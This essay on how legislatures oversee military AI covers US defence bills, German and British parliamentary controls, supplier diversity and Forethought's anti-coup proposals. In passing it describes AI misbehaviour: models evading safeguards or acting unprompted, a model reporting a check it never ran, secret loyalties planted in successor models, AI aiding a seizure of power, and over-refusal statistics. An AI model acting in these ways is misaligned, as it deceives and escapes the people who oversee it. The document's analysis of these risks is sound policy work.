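By 8 December the two chambers had published different versions and had not agreed on a compromise. *Competing defense bills emerge* (Cole, 2026) reports that neither version included Trump's new name for the Pentagon, the Department of War, which Republicans in both chambers had supported earlier. The U.S. House version keeps the test repository and regional hubs, and includes a pilot programme on automated data security for AI systems. How much of the Senate committee's AI framework becomes law depends on the negotiations.

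The House text is 4,110 pages long, and the House Rules Committee planned to meet on it the day after its release (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). At two minutes a page, reading it would take 137 hours. Members rely on committee staff and party leaders to tell them what it contains, so a few negotiators can weaken a safeguard without most of their colleagues noticing.

### AI in the intelligence agencies

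The House text also contains the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2027. According to Lawfare, the NDAA for 2026 already requires every intelligence agency to track the effectiveness, safety, fairness and transparency of its AI. With these records, an agency can notice when a model starts to perform worse. But the agency writes the records itself, and they might contain no sign of a problem if the model worked well at something the agency should not have been doing.

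Legislators might want to know, for example, that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos while another part of the same department was arguing in court that Anthropic could secretly corrupt its models. A committee with the agency's evaluation of Mythos could have asked officials which view they believed. The public learned of the contradiction from news reports.

The intelligence committees can question officials in closed session about programmes that other members know little about, but they depend heavily on what the agencies volunteer. They and the armed services committees divide their work by department and budget, not by software, so a model that serves both intelligence analysts and military commanders can escape proper oversight by either. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy avoided this problem by handling all atomic matters, but it came to promote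 the technology.

According to LawAI, the 2026 law also created an AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior Pentagon officials make policy on the risks of advanced AI, including systems as generally capable as humans. The officials will probably learn a good deal, but legislators benefit only when those officials testify or share their work.

### A theft of model weights under the Banks–Gillibrand bill

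Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Gillibrand have proposed the most detailed reporting rules for AI suppliers. Their 18-page bill, described in Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026), would give the defence secretary 180 days to issue regulations for companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million and meet some other conditions. These companies would have to report their security practices, who has access to the weights and training of their models, and past cases in which models evaded safeguards or took unprompted actions. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would also have to report a security incident, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours of its discovery, and a serious flaw or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days of discovering that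 it is material.

Suppose a company with a $150 million contract certifies its information in January. On 1 March an engineer copies the weights of its newest model and sells them to a foreign intelligence service. The company's security team discovers the theft on 20 March, so the company must tell the Pentagon by 23 March, more than three weeks after it happened. Officials can compare the January information with who actually had access, warn the units that use the model and start an investigation, but they can't get the weights back. They also have to consider whether the model is still safe to use, because the foreign service can study its copy for weaknesses unobserved.

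In Vincent's account, the reports go to the Pentagon, not to Congress. Legislators might hear about the theft in a classified briefing, from an official who decided to tell them, or from the press. The Pentagon would have some reason to delay telling them, particularly if it had recently praised the supplier. Gillibrand's earlier bill, the June one on nuclear targeting, had similar deadlines for contractors but would also have required the defence secretary to notify the two armed services committees within seven days, according to PolicyRisk. If those seven days began with the company's report, the committees would know by 30 March. Adding the same duty to the newer bill would require nothing more of the company, since the Pentagon would already have the report.

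Once discovered, a theft is easier to recognise as serious than worrying behaviour in a model. Engineers might notice in April that a model sometimes reports finishing a check it never ran, then spend six weeks deciding whether this is material before the seven days even begin. The regulations could reduce this problem by listing kinds of behaviour that a company must always report.

The $100 million threshold could also leave out important suppliers, since a supplier's importance depends less on the size of its contract than on whether the military could carry on without its model. The frontier-model contracts of 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, so whether they qualify may depend on whether the regulations count the maximum value or the money actually committed. Anthropic first reached the classified networks through Palantir, and a developer that works only as a subcontractor might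 have no qualifying contract of its own.

If all eight companies with classified agreements qualified, the Pentagon would receive about 32 certificates a year, which is a manageable number. Reading them properly would require people who know how developers protect weights and test models, and the Pentagon has to compete with those developers for staff. But officials could act on what they learned by suspending a model or declining to renew a contract.

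The sponsors want this information for somewhat different reasons. Banks is mainly concerned about spies and thieves, while Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI without sensible safeguards. These combined concerns may help the bill pass, but it would also give the executive much more information about its suppliers' weaknesses. After the Anthropic dispute, a company might fear that an official would use an honest report to justify excluding it. Giving the committees the same reports would make that harder, because legislators could compare how the Pentagon treated companies with similar problems.

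Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes Banks's reporting rules as part of the National Defense Authorization Act. A House amendment from June contained closely related provisions on insider threats (House Rules Committee, 2026). Banks's rules had not become law by 9 December.

### The Bundestag's votes on drones

The German Bundestag's budget committee votes on each military contract above €25 million before the defence ministry signs it, a power that Congress lacks. In February 2026 it approved drones from Helsing and Stark that rely heavily on software. Helsing's HX-2, for example, is designed to find and follow a target even when jamming has cut its radio link.

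The committee capped the two contracts at less than half of the planned total, so members can see how the first drones perform before they vote on the rest. They can also ask about a supplier's owners, such as Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir who has invested in Stark. A legislature that could only examine the deal after it was made would have much less influence over what the ministry did about such a stake.

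The Bundestag also has its own office for technology assessment, which published a long study of autonomous weapons in 2020. Congress closed its equivalent in 1995, though GAO has since taken over part of the work.

However, a threshold in euros suits hardware better than software. A batch of 115 field kitchens went to the committee, whereas a €20 million licence for software that recommends targets would not need its approval. After the committee had approved a drone purchase, an update could change how the drone recognises tanks, and no new vote would follow if the update were cheap or already included in the contract. The committee could make its approval conditional on safeguards such as a report on every update that changes how a weapon selects targets.

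The governing parties hold a majority on the committee and rarely want to defeat their own defence minister. The committee's influence comes mostly from conditions and delays. Caps like those on the drone contracts are probably the most that a minister's allies will usually impose, but they give a legislature much more influence than a notice after the contract is signed.

### Britain's Parliament and Palantir

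The British Parliament votes on the defence ministry's total spending but not on individual contracts. That vote is close to a formality. The House of Commons last refused a spending request in 1919, when it declined to fund a second bathroom for the Lord Chancellor.

In December 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence awarded Palantir a three-year contract for data analysis software, worth about £240 million, without a competition. A 2022 agreement had been worth £75 million. In Germany, a contract of this size would have gone to the budget committee before it was signed, but British members of parliament could only ask ministers to justify the decision afterwards.

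Members have other ways to get information. Committees can call ministers and executives to give evidence, and one questioned the head of Palantir's British business in public in 2025. The National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, can examine whether a contract was good value. A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 studying AI in weapons, and recommended that the government ban AI in nuclear command and control. But the government can reject a committee's advice, and an audit of a three-year licence may come only after the armed forces depend on the product.

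The Commons can also use a motion called a humble address to order ministers to hand over papers. In February 2026 it used one to demand papers about Peter Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington, whose lobbying firm had worked for Palantir. Members insisted that papers the government thought too sensitive to publish should go to the Intelligence and Security Committee, a small group of parliamentarians who can read secret material. That arrangement came from a scandal that threatened the government's majority, and questions about an ordinary software contract seldom create that much pressure.

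Britain therefore has active committees and capable auditors, but its Parliament has little power to stop a purchase. Parliament might still learn more about a contract than a member of the Bundestag who has one afternoon to read the papers before a vote.

### Secrecy, leaks and unread reports

Members of Congress can generally read classified reports because of their office, but most of their staff need a security clearance, and many members have no aide with access to the most closely held programmes. A senator might have to read a technical report in a secure room, without an expert to explain it, and then could not describe it to voters or to an outside scientist. Members of the German parliament also have to read secret contract papers in a secure room. A legislature can therefore have all the relevant information and still be unable to start a public debate about it.

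The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in its proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that he could not be questioned about it. Few members would risk this to reveal a software fault, since they could lose their colleagues' trust and their committee's access to future briefings.

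Legislators can also drop an investigation because its subject is secret. In 1943 the Truman Committee stopped asking about a huge plant at Hanford after the secretary of war told Truman that the work was secret and should be left alone. The plant was built to make plutonium for the atomic bomb, so the request was justified, but Truman had no way to check that. A legislator who gets the same request about an AI system today has no way to check it either.

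Officials have good reasons to worry about leaks. A full report on how to make a military model misbehave would be valuable to an enemy, and a leak becomes more likely as more people read it. But most oversight does not require that much detail. The Pentagon's testing office has long published unclassified reports and put sensitive findings in classified ones. AI incident reports could work the same way. The public would learn how many serious failures had occurred and whether the Pentagon had fixed them, and the committees would receive the technical details.

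Most of the American measures would cause little delay, because they require records or notices and don't make the Pentagon wait for permission. A vote before each contract or a test can take longer. The 72-hour reporting deadline could distract a company's security staff while they are trying to stop a theft. A short first report, with details to follow, would solve most of that problem.

A more serious objection is that Congress already asks for more reports than it can use. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1*, one panel's list of requests for the 2027 bill, asks for a plan for a defence AI institute, a briefing on foreign efforts to modify the weather, and a report on how the Pentagon gathers its workforce's views on AI systems after deploying them. The workforce report could be very useful, because soldiers and analysts are likely to notice a model's failures first.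 It could also go unread if no member or aide is responsible for following it up.

Reports have more effect when a committee ties them to money or writes their recommendations into law. The House text of 8 December, for example, has a section on carrying out GAO's recommendations about the F-35's incentive fees and technical data.

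## Proposals to spread control over military AI

Better reporting would tell Congress more about military AI without changing who controls it, while other proposals would divide that control. The Pentagon could buy from several suppliers, the government could rebuild its technical skills, legislatures and courts could get their own advanced AI, and developers could build limits into their models. Most of these proposals work well against either a dominant company or an overreaching official, but much less well against the other.

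### Several suppliers

In May 2025 Senators Elizabeth Warren (Democrat, Massachusetts) and Eric Schmitt (Republican, Missouri) introduced a bill on how the Pentagon buys cloud computing, data systems and foundation models (large general-purpose models on which companies build other products). The U.S. Senate's *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Pentagon to hold a competition for each purchase and keep exclusive rights to government data. It would also favour systems that let data and programs move between cloud companies, unless this was infeasible or dangerous to national security. Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) argued that consolidation can raise prices, concentrate risk and stifle innovation. According to MeriTalk, Warren had earlier complained that "all of our eggs are in one giant Silicon Valley basket".

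Under one proposal, companies with at least $50 million in Pentagon contracts in any of the previous five years could not train their commercial products on military data without express permission. Otherwise, the first company to win a large contract could improve its product with data its rivals never see. Procurement chiefs in the armed services could grant exemptions on national security grounds and would have to notify only the Pentagon's AI office. Congress would learn of the exemptions from a yearly report by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which would also assess market shares in military AI. The Pentagon would publish a releasable version of the report.

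In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put parts of the bill into its version of the NDAA for 2027. These included the competition rule, a preference for technology from several vendors and the ban on training, according to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*. The article describes the competition rule in one place as covering AI and cloud services, and in another as covering AI hardware and cloud computing. If the second description is accurate, the rule might not cover AI models.

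A competition does not guarantee a second supplier. The Pentagon chose the F-35 in a competition and has had one source for the airframe ever since. The Senate Armed Services Committee addressed this problem more directly for missiles. According to the committee's summary, its bill requires second sources for the rocket motors in certain munitions. A similar rule for classified networks would require two working models from different developers. The military would have to pay to secure, connect and test both, and keep its staff in practice on the one they used less. Forethought also recommends buying military AI from several providers, so that if one developer built a secret loyalty into its models, only part of the force would be using them.

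Counting contractors can exaggerate how many independent suppliers the military has. Suppose three companies win equal contracts for software that summarises intelligence, plans deliveries and spots intruders on a network. Each has its own engineers and product, but all three products run on the same developer's model. If the developer withdraws that model, or the defence secretary excludes it, all three products stop working at the same time.

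The table compares this case with three products that run on models from three unrelated developers. It assumes each developer has a 5 percent chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others.

| | Three separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration index, counting contractors | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Concentration index, counting models | 3,333 | 10,000 |
| Products lost when one developer leaves | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
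| Chance of losing at least one product in a year | 14% | 5% |
| Chance of losing all three in a year | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 20 |

Using separate models makes some disruption more likely, because more developers can leave, but makes a total loss very rare. The 5 percent figure is invented, and real departures may not be independent, since one new contract clause could drive out several developers at once. The assumption of a shared model is realistic, though, because Claude reached the classified networks through Palantir, and contractors had built it into their own products by the time Hegseth excluded it.

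Officials could guard against this by making each contractor name its base model and show that its product also works with another one. The committee's bill would lower the contract threshold for reporting a company's owners from $5 million to $500,000, according to Traders Union. That could expose suppliers that secretly share an owner, but ownership records don't show which model a product runs on.

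Having more suppliers also makes it easier for an official to replace one that objects. After Anthropic refused the any-lawful-use clause, the Pentagon turned to companies that accepted it. A company that refuses an improper request may lose the contract without stopping the request, because a willing competitor can carry it out. Legal limits on the buyer are therefore more important when it buys from many suppliers.

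### Skills and rights inside government

Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, particularly the data systems that models learn from. They would still buy commercial technology where it saves money. They accept that developing the necessary expertise would bring upfront costs and some inefficiency.

Data is a sensible place to start because the military already controls its own sensors. It has less control over how a platform such as Maven organises the data they collect. The platform needs an ontology, a scheme that records, for example, that a radar signal, a photograph and a line in a report all refer to the same truck. If only the supplier can change that scheme, the government may have to rebuild much of the system to switch suppliers, even if it owns all the data. The Senate committee's bill calls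 for a strategy to link the ontologies behind the armed forces' shared maps. Government engineers would then have to maintain the links, and a strategy alone would not fund that work.

Congress has put more effort into the right to repair, which would give the armed forces the information and legal permission to fix their own equipment. Supporters include the army secretary, Dan Driscoll, and the watchdog group POGO (2026). Both chambers passed versions for the 2026 NDAA and the White House supported the idea, but the final law left it out, as Fox News reported. Holland & Knight (2025) describes the law's inventory of technical data as a compromise.

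The bills for 2027 rely on government purpose rights, which let the government use a contractor's technical data and share it with other companies for government work, but not for their commercial products. For example, the military could give a rival repair firm the drawings of an F-35 part, but the firm could use them only to repair government aircraft. The House committee's version would give the Pentagon these rights unless a contractor showed that it needed tighter restrictions, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language*.

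The Senate committee's version would also make contractors justify restrictions, and would let troops repair their own equipment in urgent conditions. It would hold contractors accountable for falsely claiming restrictions and let the military hire other repair firms during a war, according to the Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY2027 NDAA with Military Right-To-Repair Provisions*.

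Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House committee, objected that companies would have to choose between protecting their intellectual property and working with the Pentagon, and that "many will choose to protect their IP." Rob Wittman, another Republican, feared that the government could pass a company's designs to third parties. Pat Harrigan, a Republican who proposed the House text with the Democrat Maggie Goodlander, replied that patents, copyrights and trade secrets would stay private. *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* (Robertson, 2026) reports that some legal scholars take a similar view. The committee adopted the text by voice vote.

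Neither version would have much effect on AI models. The House text exempts commercial items, and the Senate wording that Defense Daily quotes covers "noncommercial products". The Pentagon treats Maven licences as commercial, and a frontier model that any business can pay to use would probably count as commercial too. Field adds that the Senate version does not address how the rights would pass down to commercial suppliers or subcontractors.

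Even full rights would help less with a model than with an aircraft part, which a mechanic can remake from its drawings. With a model's weights, an engineer can keep it running and adjust it, but producing its successor would take the developer's training data, code and computing power.

### A design for replaceable models

If the government can't own the models, it can try to make them easier to replace. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a way to do this. By decision sovereignty they mean that the state controls:

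- which AI outputs may inform which actions
- which model receives each task
- when a model's version changes
- when a system refuses a request or refers it upwards
- what records the system keeps
- who approves the final action

A supplier can erode this control without bad intentions. It may build restrictions into a model, change the model's behaviour in an update, gain leverage because it could withdraw the model, or hold the only information that would explain a refusal. Staff may also come to expect only what the product does well.

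In this design, commercial models analyse information but never trigger an action. When an analyst asks what a column of vehicles is doing, for example, state-owned software records where the images came from and how reliable they are, then sends the task to an approved model. The software converts the model's answer into a standard format, checks it against the government's rules and passes it to someone with the authority to act. It also logs the model's version and any changes people made. If the model refuses or goes offline, the software uses another model or a simpler fallback.

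Wei and Shu propose that officials test a system by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. Three products built on the same model would fail this test. Their design could also let allies such as Poland and the United States use different models, if both models produced answers and records in the same format.

Wei and Shu's proposal is conceptual. They report no experiment and withhold the internal methods as trade secrets. Someone would still have to connect and test a second model, which the Pentagon had not done when its dispute with Anthropic began. A fallback also requires people who can work without AI, and the Senate committee's bill calls for an assessment of how AI affects essential military skills.

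A more serious weakness is that this design would give the executive most of the state's control. Control over refusals would move from a company to a ministry, so a president who wanted to remove a limit would have fewer people to persuade. Congress could reduce the danger by writing the most important rules into law and requiring that the logs go to an auditor outside the Pentagon.

### Advanced AI for legislatures, courts and auditors

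Forethought wants developers to share their AI's capabilities with several independent institutions, so that no small group has exclusive access. It also asks developers to share information about what their models can do, how the models are meant to behave and how the company is using its computing power. It wants governments to build technical capacity in the legislature as well as the executive.

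If the Pentagon used a new model to draft a thousand contract amendments in a month, GAO's auditors might have time to read only fifty. With an equally good model, they could compare every amendment with the original contract, find the ones that remove a reporting duty, and read those themselves. A judge's staff could use such a model to search a large file for evidence that officials had considered a milder measure, as long as they checked the pages it found.

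Much of the material auditors would examine is secret, so they couldn't put it into a public chatbot. They could use the Pentagon's classified network, but officials there might see their questions and learn what they were investigating. GAO would be safer with its own secure computers, cleared staff and logs that the executive branch could not open. That would be expensive, and Congress would have to insist on getting the same version of a model as the Pentagon, at the same time, because auditors using an older version might miss something officials had used a newer one to hide.

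Access could vary by institution. All members of Congress could read a summary of what the newest models can do. A technical office with security clearance could test the models without seeing any military plans. Only the responsible committees and their auditors would examine particular operations, and a court would get access when a case required it. This would keep sensitive details within small groups while letting someone outside the executive check each kind of claim.

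A better AI model does not help an auditor who lacks the documents or a committee that won't ask for them. Congress did not ask for documents in the Anthropic dispute. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had excellent access to information and still became an advocate for the programme it supervised. If the majority controlled access to AI tools, it could also gain a partisan advantage. Forethought recommends that government AI not serve partisan interests, which in a legislature would mean giving the minority the same tools.

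Auditors would also need to check each model using one from a different developer, so this remedy depends on the country having more than one good developer.

### Limits inside the models

Forethought also asks that developers' government contracts and model specifications (the documents that describe how a model should behave) include rules against helping with a coup. The rules would require models to follow the law. Models that do AI research would also have to refuse to help anyone get around security or hide a loyalty in a later model. Several independent groups would test the models by trying to make them break these rules.

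Training AI systems to follow the law would not be enough by itself. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and carry out any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits too, but managers argue that these would reduce productivity. Without such limits, the system would follow an instruction to build a secret loyalty into its successor if no law prohibited it.

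Armed forces have good reason to want AI systems that obey, because delays in combat can be deadly, but they do not demand complete obedience from soldiers. American military law presumes that an order is lawful, yet soldiers must not carry out one that is plainly criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. An AI system could follow a similar rule by refusing plainly criminal orders and sending doubtful ones to a military lawyer or a second commander. The procedure is not fully settled even for soldiers. In February 2026, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) asked Congress to clarify how the military should handle allegedly unlawful orders.

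A rule that a military AI model must refuse unlawful requests would be very unpopular if it covered every request. Suppose the armed forces send the model a million requests a day, 10 of them unlawful, and it refuses 9 of those 10 but also one in every thousand lawful requests. It would wrongly refuse about 1,000 requests a day, so 99 percent of its refusals would be mistakes, and users would soon demand a version without the rule. If the rule covered only requests about using force or monitoring citizens, say 2,000 a day including the same 10, the model would wrongly refuse about two a day and still refuse nine unlawful ones.

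These figures are invented, but they suggest that the Pentagon could have low refusal rates for ordinary work while keeping a strict check on a few dangerous uses. An any-lawful-use clause covers only lawful uses, so it does not rule out such a check. It is harder to settle who decides what is lawful. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic, a company that added a refusal rule on its own might lose all its military business.

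Voters have no say if developers write the rules on when a military AI model may refuse orders. If the defence ministry writes them, the officials whose orders the model might need to refuse will decide when it may do so. Forethought describes a scenario in which a popular president demands that AI throughout the executive branch put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the president goes ahead and the courts allow it.

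A legislature is best placed to write the basic rules. It could require military models to refuse a few specific things, such as helping to stop an election or using force against members of Congress. It could also protect developers who comply from exclusion. Specialists could turn these rules into technical requirements. The rules should be public, but testers would need to keep their questions secret so that developers could not train models to pass the tests. Legislation is slow, and a governing majority may not want to bind its own president, so Forethought suggests using procurement terms and regulation as well.

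Someone also has to check that a model follows its published rules. Forethought recommends auditing the model, its training data and its training code for secret loyalties, and having security that would stop even a company's senior executives from using a version without safeguards. Auditors would see some of the developer's most valuable secrets, and would still struggle to check a developer whose technology was far ahead of their own. Each new version would need another audit, which might not fit within the Pentagon's 30-day goal for installing new models.

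Forethought accepts that a leader trying to seize power could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that no single person could remove some of them, such as contract terms enforced by software. It also suggests that some leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. Leaders who do not know who will control the best AI in future also have a selfish reason to support limits on everyone. That reason weakens once one side is clearly ahead, so those limits are easiest to agree on early.

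### Theft, misuse and a single national project

The main objection to spreading access is that it also spreads dangerous capabilities. Each new institution with an advanced model is another place where a spy could steal it or an employee could misuse it. Suppose thieves have a 2 percent chance each year of stealing a model's weights from any one site. If five equally secure sites hold copies, the chance that thieves get the weights from at least one of them is 9.6 percent a year.

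The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could avoid creating another copy of a model by sending its questions to one that stays in a secure data centre. It could also use a version that is good at reading contracts but refuses to help design weapons. But the data centre's operator would want to monitor requests for misuse, while auditors need to keep their questions private. An independent security office could review suspicious requests without showing them to the Pentagon or the developer. Buying from several developers is harder to reconcile with security, because each developer has its own weights to protect.

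Some people would instead put the most advanced AI work into one tightly supervised national project. This would make security easier, reduce reckless competition, and let Congress supervise one programme through one budget rather than eight suppliers and their subcontractors. A public agency could also be legally required to inform legislators in ways that a private company is not.

Centralisation would weaken the other remedies, since the military would have no second supplier and auditors would have no rival model. The official in charge could also restrict access on security grounds that few people could challenge. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to make any single project "coup-proof".

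The safety gained from a single national project would depend on its lead over everyone else. In late 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public proprietary models, and about six months behind in cybersecurity. If those gaps persist, a project could not keep dangerous capabilities from foreign governments or criminals for long, and the country would have given up its competing developers for a short delay. If the project moved far ahead, its security would matter more, but so would the advantage it gave whoever controlled it at home. At present the case for a single project is weak. Evidence that a developer secretly had a large and growing lead would strengthen it, and would also make strict limits on the project's leaders more urgent.

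A coup-proof project would need to divide authority from the start. It could have a civilian board modelled on the Atomic Energy Commission and require several members to approve a new training run or the use of a model without safeguards. Congress and the courts would need their own access to the project, and a separate public laboratory would need enough computing power to test its models.

Forethought also proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. That rule is difficult to apply to an American president, who is commander-in-chief of all the armed forces. Congress could require a second official's consent before autonomous forces operate inside the country, but a president might argue that this interferes with the constitutional power of command. Congress would have a stronger legal position if it refused to fund systems that one person could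 direct alone.
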